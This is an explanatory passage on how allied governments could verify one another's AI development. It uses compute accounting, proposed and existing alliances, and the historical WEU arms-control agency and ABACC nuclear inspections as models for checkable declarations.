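# Audits between allies: how members of an international alliance can verify each other's technology development

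## Why allies would audit one another's technology

An audit between allies is a scheduled examination of one member's declarations, records and sites against rules the whole alliance has agreed to, and it ends in a written finding. Governments know such examinations mainly from arms control, usually between rivals and occasionally between partners. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has given audits between partners new relevance because, since 2024, researchers have proposed alliances around the technology and governments have begun to form them.

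Members of these alliances can gain by breaking an agreement even when they all want it to succeed. Suppose that a dozen governments agree to test every powerful AI system for dangerous abilities before release, and to keep such systems away from hostile states. All of them are safer if all comply, but one member could finance a secret project to take a military or commercial lead, let a favoured company skip the slow tests, or pass the technology to a customer outside the alliance. Its partners cannot see inside its laboratories, and a laboratory that breaks the rules looks much the same from outside as one that follows them.

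*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a proposal for an American-led AI alliance, describes how states may loosen their laws to attract capital and talent, and may go easy on their leading companies when they believe national security is at stake. How much an audit can help depends on the member. A government that would keep the rules if it were sure the others did has less reason to cheat once it has good evidence that they do. If a government means to cheat regardless, an audit helps only as far as it is likely to expose the breach. A breach is any conduct that breaks the agreed rules, whether deliberate or not.

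### The vocabulary of checking

Verification covers everything one party does to judge whether another is keeping an agreement, from studying satellite images to interviewing engineers, and audits are one part of it. An audit usually starts with a declaration, a member's formal statement of what it holds, builds or does, and then tests that statement. If a member declares three data centres and 40,000 AI chips, auditors can compare the number of chips with purchase records, count the chips at one site and ask what the machines were doing in a given month.

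Inspections are either routine or prompted by a challenge. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site and need no suspicion to justify it, much as a tax office may review a firm it has no reason to doubt. A challenge inspection follows a demand from another party that suspects a breach, and it often takes place at a site the member never declared. The difference matters diplomatically between allies because only a challenge inspection involves an accusation.

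### What there is to audit in AI

Developers build a modern AI model by setting up a very large mathematical network, feeding it text, images or other data, and having computers adjust billions of numbers until the network's output improves. This computation is called a training run. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has, for practical purposes, the model itself without paying for the training.

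Training depends on specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations side by side. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply the electricity, the cooling and the fast connections between machines. The processing power that results is called compute, and specialists count it in operations, abbreviated FLOP. The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Ten thousand of these chips, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), would carry out

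10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

An auditor who knows how many chips a site holds, how fast they run and how long they were switched on can use the same multiplication to calculate the maximum amount of training the site could have done.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware and electricity for a leading training run at about $480 million in 2025 and projects $6.6 billion for 2028. It puts the hardware for a leading cluster of chips at $3 billion, rising to about $20.6 billion, and warns that its method has significant limitations. Even if these figures are only roughly right, spending on this scale makes detecting a training run a very different task for an auditor from detecting a copied file of weights. A large run involves purchases, buildings and power contracts, all of which leave records.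 Copying the weights leaves far fewer, though the file may hold the value of the entire run. The paper also notes that developers can link data centres across borders for some training work, in which case an inspector at one site would see only part of the computation.

### How auditing a friend differs from auditing a rival

A government that audits a rival suspects it of cheating, and the rival suspects that the inspectors are spies. Both therefore rely heavily on national technical means (a state's own remote sources of information, such as satellites and signals intelligence) and bargain over which places inspectors may enter. Allies can start from a better position because their intelligence services may already exchange reports, their officials know one another, and they can ask for company records that no rival would hand over.

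In AI, the allies together also hold much of the relevant evidence. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sold the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them. Allies willing to share sales and customs records could compare them with what a member declares.

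Unequal power, however, works against audits, because the member with the most to inspect is also the one best able to refuse. According to the estimate that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, and the European Union about 5 per cent. The United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips, compared with 79,000 for the other G7 members combined.

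Recent American policy has given partners reason to notice the imbalance. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI compute. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all in the second tier, objected to having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The Trump administration later withdrew the framework. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced the American developer Anthropic to disable access to its two latest models for any foreign national, including citizens of every ally, as The National reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Because the United States can cut off its partners' access in this way, it has little to fear from an unfavourable finding by their auditors.

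Commercial rivalry complicates the choice of inspectors. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further restrict ASML's sales to China, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). ASML is also the largest shareholder in the French AI developer Mistral, with a stake of around 11 per cent. An allied inspector may well come from the home country of a competitor or of a competitor's largest shareholder.

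Accusing an ally is also awkward. A government that catches a rival in a breach may gain by publicising it. If the culprit is an ally, the government may need that ally's military bases, votes or chips the following week, so it has a motive not to pursue a doubtful finding. Allied auditors may therefore see more than adversarial ones but report a smaller share of what they find. This is plausible given how alliances behave, but there is no record yet of such audits in AI to test it against.

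### Alliances proposed and formed around AI

The three best-developed examples differ widely in what they provide for checking members. *Chips for Peace* goes furthest. O'Keefe took the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 address to the United Nations on nuclear energy, and he asks three commitments of each member:

- to regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risks
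- to share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out
- to coordinate so that non-members cannot undercut the first two commitments, among other means through export controls on chips and better protection of model weights.

The commitments are meant to support one another. Shared benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, and restrictions on outsiders keep regulated members from falling behind unregulated competitors.

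Under O'Keefe's proposal, a central organisation would issue the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. To check compliance, experts from the organisation would inspect or evaluate members, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Members would also assess one another, which he says happens at both the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Influential members would add their own intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. A member that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

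The scheme is only a sketch, and O'Keefe himself points to a gap in it. The checks cover whether a state applies the common standards to its AI industry. A member could have a sound law and a diligent regulator while its defence ministry trains a model the regulator never sees. O'Keefe thinks the scheme probably works best if private companies do most frontier development, because a state may find it harder to regulate its own projects than its firms.

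The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, proposes that "bridge powers" develop AI jointly. These countries have considerable AI talent, data and computing infrastructure but lack the scale to keep up with the United States and China on their own. They would pool all three resources, concentrate the work in a few core facilities and share the resulting models, probably under licence. Member states would oversee the project, and its appointed leaders would run it with some independence.

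That oversight covers only the joint project, and the memo contains no scheme for members to examine one another's national programmes. Joint work partly makes up for this, since engineers from several countries who share a laboratory will know a good deal about what happens there. They will know much less about a project that one member runs separately at home, or about what a member does with its own copy of shared weights. O'Keefe raised the second danger when discussing benefit-sharing, because a state might receive compute or weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

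Unlike the two proposals, Pax Silica is already in place; the US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed at the start, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The National reported 24 members in June 2026. More have joined since, including Paraguay in October, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026).

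The *Pax Silica Declaration* has no clause on audits, inspections or reporting. Its signatories recognise the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, which leaves each government to police itself. The text also does not appear to bind them as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

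On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on what counts as a sensitive technology and as critical infrastructure, called protecting both a shared endeavour, and resolved to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups, on security and resilience, might in time become a place to negotiate declarations or visits, though the text provides for neither. A more basic obstacle is that an audit needs a rule to test against, and neither declaration limits the size of a training run, requires a safety test or sets a security standard for model weights.

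Pax Silica's planned checks cover freight. In June 2026 the State Department announced Pax Pass, a system of cargo verification and faster processing for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. In August it invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", also to begin in Panama, which would combine cryptographic verification of shipments with customs declarations and shipping records. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract or that work had begun (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A working system could help partners find out where chips went, but it would not show what a member did with them after delivery.

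The European Union comes closer to auditing AI development, although it is a legal order with its own courts and not simply an alliance. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and demand documents from the companies that provide them, with enforcement powers that began in August 2026. However, the Commission does not examine a member government's programme on behalf of the others. The Act also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and a government's secret project would most likely fall under that exclusion.

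### The case against

Opponents of such audits have serious arguments. O'Keefe concedes that nobody knows whether monitoring and enforcement can work at a cost acceptable to members and their citizens, and he adds that multilateral arms control has persistently struggled for funds. Inspections could also leak the information they are supposed to protect. Abecassis and colleagues observe that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets and much less on patents. A trade secret loses its value once a competitor learns it, so every additional visitor is a risk. A partner that has shared intelligence for decades may also be insulted by a request to search its laboratories, taking it as a sign that it is no longer trusted. Finally, the most dangerous project may belong to a state outside the alliance. China held about 15 per cent of AI compute in late 2025, and audits among American allies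 would reveal nothing about how China uses it.

The last of these objections applies to any set of rules that leaves out a major power, whether or not the members check one another. O'Keefe's answer is to deny outsiders advanced chips, which will work less well if China builds its own semiconductor industry. An alliance can limit cost and leakage by adjusting how often inspectors visit and what they may see. Allies can also accept inspections despite the insult. The continental members of the Western European Union, a Cold War defence pact, let a common agency inspect their armaments.

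## Two partnerships that inspected their own members

In 1955 seven West European allies placed their armaments on the continent under a common inspection agency. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites since the early 1990s. Both partnerships kept inspecting for decades, and their records show how often inspectors visited, what they counted and where a member turned them away.

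### French fear and a German promise

The European agency grew out of French fear of a rearmed Germany. Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had promised one another military help in the Brussels Treaty of March 1948, whose preamble listed renewed German aggression among the dangers. After the Korean War began in 1950, NATO wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. France accepted that the soldiers were needed but did not want Germany to command them freely.

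Dankward Gerhold's chapter in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a United Nations volume edited by Tanner (1992), describes the bargaining that followed. France first proposed a European Defence Community, an integrated army that would include German troops. Its treaty, signed in 1952, would have required members to get permission to produce almost any war material, and barred plants in most of Germany, including the industrial Ruhr, from getting it. It would also have taken most French forces out of national control, and the French National Assembly shelved it in August 1954.

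Britain quickly proposed a replacement in which West Germany and Italy would join the Brussels Treaty and West Germany would enter NATO as a sovereign state. Nine governments, including the United States and Canada, settled the terms in London that autumn. On 23 October 1954 the seven European members signed the *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954), which renamed their alliance the Western European Union.

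Chancellor Konrad Adenauer made this acceptable to France by declaring that Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. His pledge also covered long-range and guided missiles, strategic bombers, certain naval mines, warships above 3,000 tons and submarines above 350 tons.

The promise covered only manufacture in Germany. Germany could still buy the forbidden weapons, and its scientists could work on them abroad. The historian Jenny Raflik, in *Arms control*, describes how close they came to doing so. In November 1957 the French defence minister proposed that German researchers join French military laboratories, and within days France, Germany and Italy had signed a secret agreement on cooperation. The other members of Western European Union (WEU) heard of it afterwards, and a search of every factory in Germany would not have revealed it.

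To avoid singling Germany out, the allies gave the new Agency for the Control of Armaments (ACA) two tasks. It had to confirm that Germany was not making the weapons it had renounced, and that no member held more heavy weapons on the continent than the alliance had approved. These included guns above 90 millimetres, tanks, missiles, larger warships and most military aircraft. All seven governments could therefore present the inspections as an obligation they shared.

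The second task was less demanding than it sounds. For forces under NATO command, NATO's yearly planning set the approved levels, and during the Cold War NATO nearly always wanted more weapons. Its members could raise the ceilings by unanimous vote. For troops meant for overseas duty, the WEU Council, where the seven governments met, was to accept whatever levels it received. Gerhold concludes that the controls on quantities were book-keeping instruments.

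### The yearly cycle

The ACA opened in Paris in June 1955. Early each year it sent every member a questionnaire, and the replies served as the members' declarations. Each government had to state how many controlled weapons its forces needed, how many it held on 1 January and where, how many it expected from factories, foreign purchases and military aid, and how many it would hold on 31 December. It also reported exports and defence spending. The usual deadline was mid-April.

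Analysts then compared the replies with the figures the same governments had given NATO for its annual review, and with American and Canadian records of military aid. To check factory output, they read newspapers, trade journals and advertisements. They also checked budgets, since a defence ministry still had to pay for any tanks it left off a form. According to Tanner's volume, budgets proved an excellent test as long as the analysts understood each country's accounting and allowed for late deliveries.

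The Agency's biggest difficulty with this paperwork was that much of it covered weapons members only planned to acquire, and these often did not appear on time. Weapons in transit between allies were also a recurring problem, because sometimes both governments reported them and sometimes neither did, each leaving it to the other.

Visits followed the paperwork, and the rules that the WEU Council adopted in 1956 gave the host government at least five working days' notice, though the Director could shorten this in special cases. The host could also alert the depot or factory unless the Director asked it not to, according to the text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad's *Regulations drawn up in execution of Article XI of Protocol No. IV* (1960). These rules were gentler than the press had expected. A report from Paris in October 1954, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers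 Past, described "snap checks" and free access on demand.

Short notice could hinder the inspectors. In May 1975 an ACA team visited the French aerospace company SNIAS after giving its sites less than 24 hours' warning. The company had not had time to prepare its production figures, so the Agency's head of inspections wanted to avoid a repetition. *Armaments control*, a set of archive summaries published by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, describes the episode.

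An inspection team usually had three experts. One had to speak the host country's language and was in most cases a citizen of that country, according to the *Note d'information sur l'Agence pour le contrôle des armements de l'UEO*, a memorandum that the WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments circulated in March 1971. The inspectors carried a written order stating the purpose and date of the visit. They could question the people in charge, enter the premises, read the accounts and copy extracts from them.

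At a depot, the team first calculated the expected stock from the depot's records, taking the amount declared for 1 January, adding what had arrived since and subtracting what had left. It then compared the result with the weapons in store, counting everything where it could and a sample where there was too much ammunition to count in full.

Factories were harder to inspect because their output could differ from the declared plan without any breach, for example if raw material prices rose unexpectedly or a plant was making up the previous year's shortfall. Admiral Cantù, a former Director whom Gerhold cites, found that inspectors had to visit the same plants over several years to reach the accuracy they needed. On a first visit, they could usually judge only whether a factory's figures were plausible.

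Inspectors needed other methods to check that Germany made no forbidden weapons. If a product also had civilian uses, as many chemicals do, they could measure how much the plant made and trace where it went. If a product had no civilian uses, they looked for signs of forbidden work and tried to satisfy themselves that there were none.

The treaty required that inspections not be "of a routine character". Inspectors still needed no suspicion to visit a declared depot, so later arms control would have called these inspections routine. The clause evidently concerned when inspections took place and how they were chosen. Every member filled in the questionnaire every year, but the Director decided case by case which sites to visit and what to examine there. A depot commander therefore knew when the forms were due but could not predict a visit more than about a week ahead. Cantù's finding about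 factories limited this unpredictability, because a team that must return to the same plant every year becomes fairly predictable.

The Agency had much weaker powers over undeclared sites. It could inspect only the depots and plants on a list that the member governments supplied. If the Director suspected forbidden production elsewhere, he had to approach the host government and, if necessary, the Council. He could then order a "visit" to the site, but not a full inspection or a test check until the site was on the list. A member hiding a factory therefore had several warnings before anyone could examine it properly.

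### Inspectors and inspections

Accounts of the Agency's size differ because they count different people. Tanner's volume gives a staff of 52, while Raflik mentions some 20 experts. The Agency's 1971 memorandum lists about fifty people in all, about twenty of them specialists in defence and weapons technology. The rest presumably handled administration and support.

These few specialists travelled often. The WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments' *Note d'information sur l'Agence pour le contrôle des armements de l'UEO* (1964) reports 325 on-site checks in its first eight years. By 1971 the Agency put the total for fifteen years at about 850. That works out to roughly 41 checks a year at first and 75 a year later. The later rate is close to the average of 70 that Cantù gave for 1968 to 1973. With twenty experts working in teams of three, 75 checks a year would have meant about eleven trips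 for each expert.

Germany received a large share of the early inspections. Edward Heath, then a British minister, told the House of Commons that the ACA had carried out 20 inspections there in 1960, 18 in 1961 and 22 in 1962 (Hansard, 1963). If the yearly total was near its early average, about half of all inspections were in Germany. The inspectors paid particular attention to missiles. In 1962 they visited three missile depots, three missile units and an institution that did civilian rocket research. Heath said that the ACA had declared itself satisfied.

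### What the members withheld

The French had worried that Germany would exceed its limits, but Germany was slow even to reach them and did not assemble its twelve planned divisions until the end of 1963. Most of the trouble came from France and Britain, the two members with their own nuclear weapons.

Britain obtained the widest exemption before the Agency opened. The controls applied only to mainland Europe, so inspectors could not enter any depot, shipyard or laboratory in the United Kingdom. In exchange, Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent. When Britain decided in 1957 to withdraw forces, France asked the Agency to watch for members that fell below their promised strength as well as those that exceeded it.

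British sites on the European mainland were only partly open to inspection. ACA staff had no right to inspect units and depots under NATO command on their own. NATO officers and ACA inspectors usually inspected them together, which worked well enough because armies often kept NATO and national equipment in the same buildings. Britain, however, argued that its continental depots were NATO facilities and that the ACA therefore had very limited rights there, and in 1962 it used this argument to keep inspectors away from its nuclear storage sites.

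France went further over nuclear weapons. A member that had not renounced nuclear weapons could build them, but once production passed the experimental stage, the Council was to decide by majority vote how many it could keep on the continent. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and never submitted its stockpile. French diplomats pointed out that American nuclear weapons in Europe were outside WEU's control, so a ceiling would in practice bind only France. Their fairness argument had some merit, but France still exempted itself from a rule it had signed.

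France also obstructed the ACA's own preparations. In 1959 it objected that hiring a nuclear expert was unnecessary and premature, although all the other delegations disagreed. According to CVCE, the ACA still had no such expert when it reported on 1967. During the 1975 visit to SNIAS, the inspectors asked to see Pluton, a short-range nuclear missile, and were refused. By 1979 France was opposing inspections of units equipped to deliver nuclear weapons. ACA officials protested that they regularly examined similar equipment in other countries and called the exception discriminatory in practice.

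The gap affected the promise that had led to the ACA's creation. In December 1968 a British minister told Parliament that the Agency did not control atomic weapons at all, and that Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority, applied safeguards to all of Germany's nuclear activities (Hansard, 1968). German nuclear material was therefore checked, but by a different organisation with a different mandate. In 1964 the ACA claimed that its trial work had shown for the first time that controlling biological weapons was feasible, yet in 1973 the Council still listed them among the weapons outside its control.

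The inspectors' legal powers were also incomplete. Governments could order their own officers to open a depot, but a private manufacturer might refuse. In December 1957 the members signed a convention under which an international tribunal would rule on such refusals and companies could claim compensation for damage. France never ratified it, so it never entered into force. In 1961 Germany passed its own law to apply the convention, and German authorities could investigate a company that turned inspectors away. Elsewhere the Agency relied more on goodwill. After trial inspections of French factories in 1958, it reported very friendly relations but admitted that these depended on its accepting limits set by the French.

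The visits nevertheless caught errors and omissions. In the summer of 1957, inspectors at French depots found that the stocks recorded in the books differed considerably from the quantities reported in the questionnaire. In 1970, ACA officials noted that France had failed to declare Mirage V fighters built for Argentina and others built for Israel but kept in France by a French embargo. Raflik links the omission to a gap in the rules, under which the Agency monitored weapons for members' own armies but not weapons made for export.

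In the Mirage case, the head of the Agency's information division suggested that it informally invite the French authorities to supply the missing data as soon as possible. British diplomats were equally discreet in 1966, when they listed seven French "sins" against WEU in an internal note. These are isolated cases, but they fit the expectation that allied auditors report less than they see.

In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1959), one speaker warned that if "seven friends" could not maintain effective control of armaments, a summit with the Soviet Union had little hope of doing so. The speaker assumed that arms control is easier among friends. In WEU, inspectors got into depots quickly because the members were friends, but for the same reason the other members were reluctant to press France when it refused.

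Gerhold judges that the control regime worked satisfactorily on the whole, mainly because Germany wanted to show that it was complying. Raflik credits the Agency with restoring trust between France and Germany, though other institutions were also bringing the two countries closer in those years. Both assessments concern Germany, the member everyone had expected to be the problem, but they offer little evidence of how the system would have handled a German government that wanted to cheat.

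### How the German restrictions ended

The allies relaxed the restrictions on Germany gradually. Each change required a request from Germany, a recommendation from the Supreme Commander of NATO forces in Europe, and a two-thirds majority in the WEU Council. The Council amended the list of restrictions eleven times, and six of the changes concerned only the navy.

In 1955, German officers thought the planned ceiling on their navy was too low. To start the process of raising it, they needed NATO to assign the navy a larger mission. Tanner's volume recounts that a draft letter describing such a mission was "forgotten" on a desk at the Supreme Commander's headquarters and came back about a month later with his signature. By 1957, the German navy had 1,980 more personnel than the original ceiling allowed and two submarines, although the plan had provided for none.

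In 1968, however, the Council added a restriction, banning Germany from building nuclear propulsion for warships as the country prepared to launch a nuclear-powered merchant ship for research. The merchant ship broke no rule, but the other members apparently expected Germany to request nuclear submarines next.

Commercial pressure eventually turned Germany against the system. For years German industry had enough civilian work and paid little attention to the limits. In the recession after the first oil crisis, German shipyards sought foreign naval orders to stay in business, and they lost some large ones to neighbouring countries because the ships were larger than Germany was allowed to build. By then the restrictions protected the other allies' technological lead as well as their security.

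Germany sounded out its partners and found that an economic argument would not win the votes, so it argued instead that it could not help NATO reduce the cost of weapons unless it could take part on equal terms. The Council lifted the limits on warships in July 1980 and the remaining limits on conventional production in June 1984. The Soviet Union was the only state to protest in 1984.

Some governments hesitated to lift the restrictions because doing so would leave the ACA's staff without enough work, and ministers had to find the Agency new tasks, such as studies of arms control and European armaments cooperation. In 1981 the British Foreign Office had wanted fewer inspections to save money, while France and Italy resisted cuts. At a meeting in Rome in October 1984, ministers agreed to end the counts of conventional weapons by 1 January 1986 and to keep the controls on atomic, biological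 and chemical weapons unchanged. The protocol that provided the legal basis remained in force until 30 June 2011, after the parties gave notice in June 2010, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Protocol No.IV on the Agency of Western European Union* (1954).

### Argentina and Brazil: inspection by the neighbour

In 1992, Gerhold thought it very unlikely that states would revive a scheme like the ACA, but Argentina and Brazil had just created an inspectorate of their own. Under military rule, both countries had developed ways to enrich uranium outside full international safeguards. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at much higher enrichment, a weapon, so each country had reason to wonder whether the other was preparing a bomb. In the later 1980s, after both had returned to civilian government, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants, and the visits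 helped prepare a formal arrangement.

The two governments signed an agreement on the exclusively peaceful use of nuclear energy on 18 July 1991, and it came into force that December. It created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. The agreement's rules cover all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries. Unlike Britain in WEU, neither country has a general exemption for any branch of its armed forces or any part of its territory.

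ABACC works much like financial accounting. Operators record every quantity of uranium or plutonium that enters, leaves or changes form in a plant, and the two countries send reports based on these records. ABACC checks the reports against the operators' books and then against the material itself. Inspectors measure and sample the material, attach seals that reveal tampering, and leave cameras running between visits. They also visit plants to check that the layout matches the design information the country supplied, since an undeclared pipe or room could be used to divert material.

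ABACC's most unusual feature is that Argentine inspectors go to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors go to Argentine ones. Each country nominates people who work in its nuclear industry, and ABACC's governing commission appoints them and calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them as permanent staff. In 2024 ABACC used 27 of the 53 Brazilian inspectors on its list and 28 of the 47 Argentine ones, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

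The rest of the organisation is also evenly balanced. Two commissioners from each country supervise a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians, and the Secretary and Deputy Secretary swap posts every year. Neither country can outvote the other, which protects both from an unfair finding but could cause a deadlock over a real breach.

### Working with the IAEA

Argentina and Brazil also accepted outside inspection, so other countries did not have to rely on their word. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes worldwide. It took effect in March 1994. ABACC, which the two countries run themselves, and the IAEA now inspect the same nuclear material.

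ABACC and the IAEA share much of the work to avoid duplication. ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint visits, and the two organisations use the same measuring equipment and audit records together. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries at the end of 2024. Each organisation still reaches its own conclusion. ABACC's Secretary, Marco Marzo, says in *NPT with Marzo* that the IAEA has to take ABACC's findings into account because the four-party agreement builds on the system that ABACC applies.

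ABACC's recent activity is easy to measure. The figures for 2024 by type of visit were:

| Activity in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full checks of a site's nuclear inventory | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Design visits | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Total inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The first three rows make up the 112 inspections that ABACC counts for the year. Brazil had half as many sites under inspection as Argentina but required more than twice as many inspector-days. Much of the difference arose because the operator of Brazil's Angra 2 power station moved spent fuel into dry storage between April and September, and inspectors stayed almost continuously to watch the transfer.

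The annual report contains small contradictions. It gives the number of facilities as 76 in one place and 75 in another. The Secretary's foreword says inspection effort rose by nearly 40 per cent, but the summary gives 60 per cent and uses the 40 per cent figure for inspectors' availability, so the foreword probably has the wrong figure. These contradictions don't cast doubt on the nuclear accounts, but they show that an inspectorate's statistics need checking too.

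ABACC carried out its thousandth inspection in 2000, according to ABACC (2026). By April 2025 the total had passed 3,500, more than 350 of them unannounced, according to Marzo (2025). ABACC has therefore averaged a little over 100 inspections a year since 2000. It lists 119 inspections at 75 facilities for 2025. It found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken its commitments.

### Disputes over access

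The best-known disputes in this system have been between the partners and outsiders. In 2004 Brazil restricted IAEA inspectors' view of the centrifuges that enrich uranium at its Resende plant, because it wanted to protect their design. After months of argument, the inspectors accepted a partial view. Both governments have also long resisted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to places where a country has declared no nuclear material. They have argued that their existing obligations, including mutual inspection, provide enough assurance. Critics reply that other countries may still have doubts even if the two neighbours are satisfied with each other.

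Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which will be a harder test for ABACC because its fuel will be difficult to inspect at sea and its reactor is a military secret. World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development* reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said ABACC's importance would grow as the project proceeds. Inspectors will have to account for the fuel without learning how the submarine works, and Argentina has no equivalent vessel that Brazil could demand to inspect in return.

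### The two designs compared

The other WEU members wanted to control Germany, and they extended some of the controls to every member so that Germany would accept them. Germany so had more to gain from ending the system than from keeping it, and once it had regained its standing it worked to have the restrictions removed. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, accepted the same duties towards each other. Both have a continuing reason to stay, because a state that withdrew could no longer inspect the other's programme. Kassenova (2017), in *Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina*, calls ABACC's role in strengthening confidence indispensable.

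Their choice of inspectors reflects the same difference. An ACA team was international and usually included a citizen of the host country, who helped with language and made the visit less like a search by foreigners, but whose loyalties could be divided. ABACC sends only the neighbour's nationals, who have the strongest motive to notice something wrong. They work in the nuclear industry, so they know where to look, but they might also learn something useful to their employers. This rule is simple with two members, but an alliance of a dozen would have to decide who inspects whom, and companies would object to some of the choices.

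ABACC also has an easier material to count, because uranium taken from a plant leaves a gap between one inventory and the next, although measurement errors can hide small losses. The ACA counted many kinds of weapon, and its staff had to agree with governments on whether a training aircraft that could carry bombs belonged on the list. Missing AI chips would also leave a gap in an inventory, but model weights can be copied without leaving one.

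Argentina and Brazil also have an outside inspector, the IAEA, which would still be examining the same material if they were tempted to overlook each other's breaches. The ACA could compare its figures with NATO's, but NATO's came from the same governments that answered the ACA's questionnaire. AI has no established counterpart to the IAEA, so allies who adopted mutual inspection today would have to build an outside check themselves or do without one.

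The distribution of power among members matters most for an AI alliance. Argentina and Brazil are the only members of their system, neither has nuclear weapons, and each needs the other's cooperation to make inspection work. The WEU's members had unequal standing, and its strongest military powers kept their most sensitive technology out of reach while the inspectors concentrated on Germany. The United States would be better placed to shield its technology from inspection than France or Britain was, because of its lead in compute.

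## What members declare, and how a promise becomes checkable

The European and South American inspectorates both relied on written declarations of quantities, such as tanks held or uranium shipped, which inspectors could check. Members of an AI alliance may prefer to promise to "develop AI safely", which no inspector can test, because two competent inspectors could see the same work at the same laboratory and disagree about whether it was safe.

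### From a goal to a claim

To be checkable, a claim must specify an object, a unit, a threshold, a period and the record that would prove it. "No training run above 10^26 FLOP without notice" specifies the object (a training run), the unit (FLOP) and the threshold (10^26), but not the period or the record. A full version might read: "No developer in a member's territory will start a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP unless the member has notified the alliance 30 days earlier, and the developer will keep the computer logs for five years." An auditor who finds logs of a larger run but no notice has found a breach.

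The claim also needs definitions that are hard to get around. Developers usually train a model in stages, with one very long run followed by shorter ones that refine it, and the alliance would have to add up the compute used in all of them. If the rule applied to each stage separately, a developer could use 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the first stage and the same again in the second without having to give notice of either, although the finished model took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

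*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that shows how much detail such definitions need. The treaty aims to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, so it would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. These limits are far stricter than most allies would accept, but the counting rules would also suit a looser agreement. For example, chips can calculate faster at lower numerical precision, so a developer might argue that its low-precision operations should count for less. The draft rules this out by counting either the operations performed or their equivalent at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

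FLOP is a stand-in for danger, which nobody knows how to measure in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, explains that a direct ban on dangerous AI development is unworkable because people understand the dangers too poorly. Scher and Thiergart therefore look for ways to confirm that chips are not carrying out large training runs. Scher and his co-authors on the draft treaty say they would rather limit what AI systems can do, but no one can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

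A stand-in will misclassify some models. A small model trained on specialised biological data might be dangerous and still fall below the threshold, while a harmless medical model might exceed it. The draft treaty allows exemptions for harmless models above the threshold, but members would need other rules for dangerous models below it. Still, using a number prevents arguments about wording. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

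### The uranium account

Nuclear inspectors have the most developed method for testing a declaration. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes material accountancy, the bookkeeping that ABACC also checks, as the fundamental safeguards measure. At the end of each period the operator of a plant measures the material and compares the result with what the records predict. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. In the notation of DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy:

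MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

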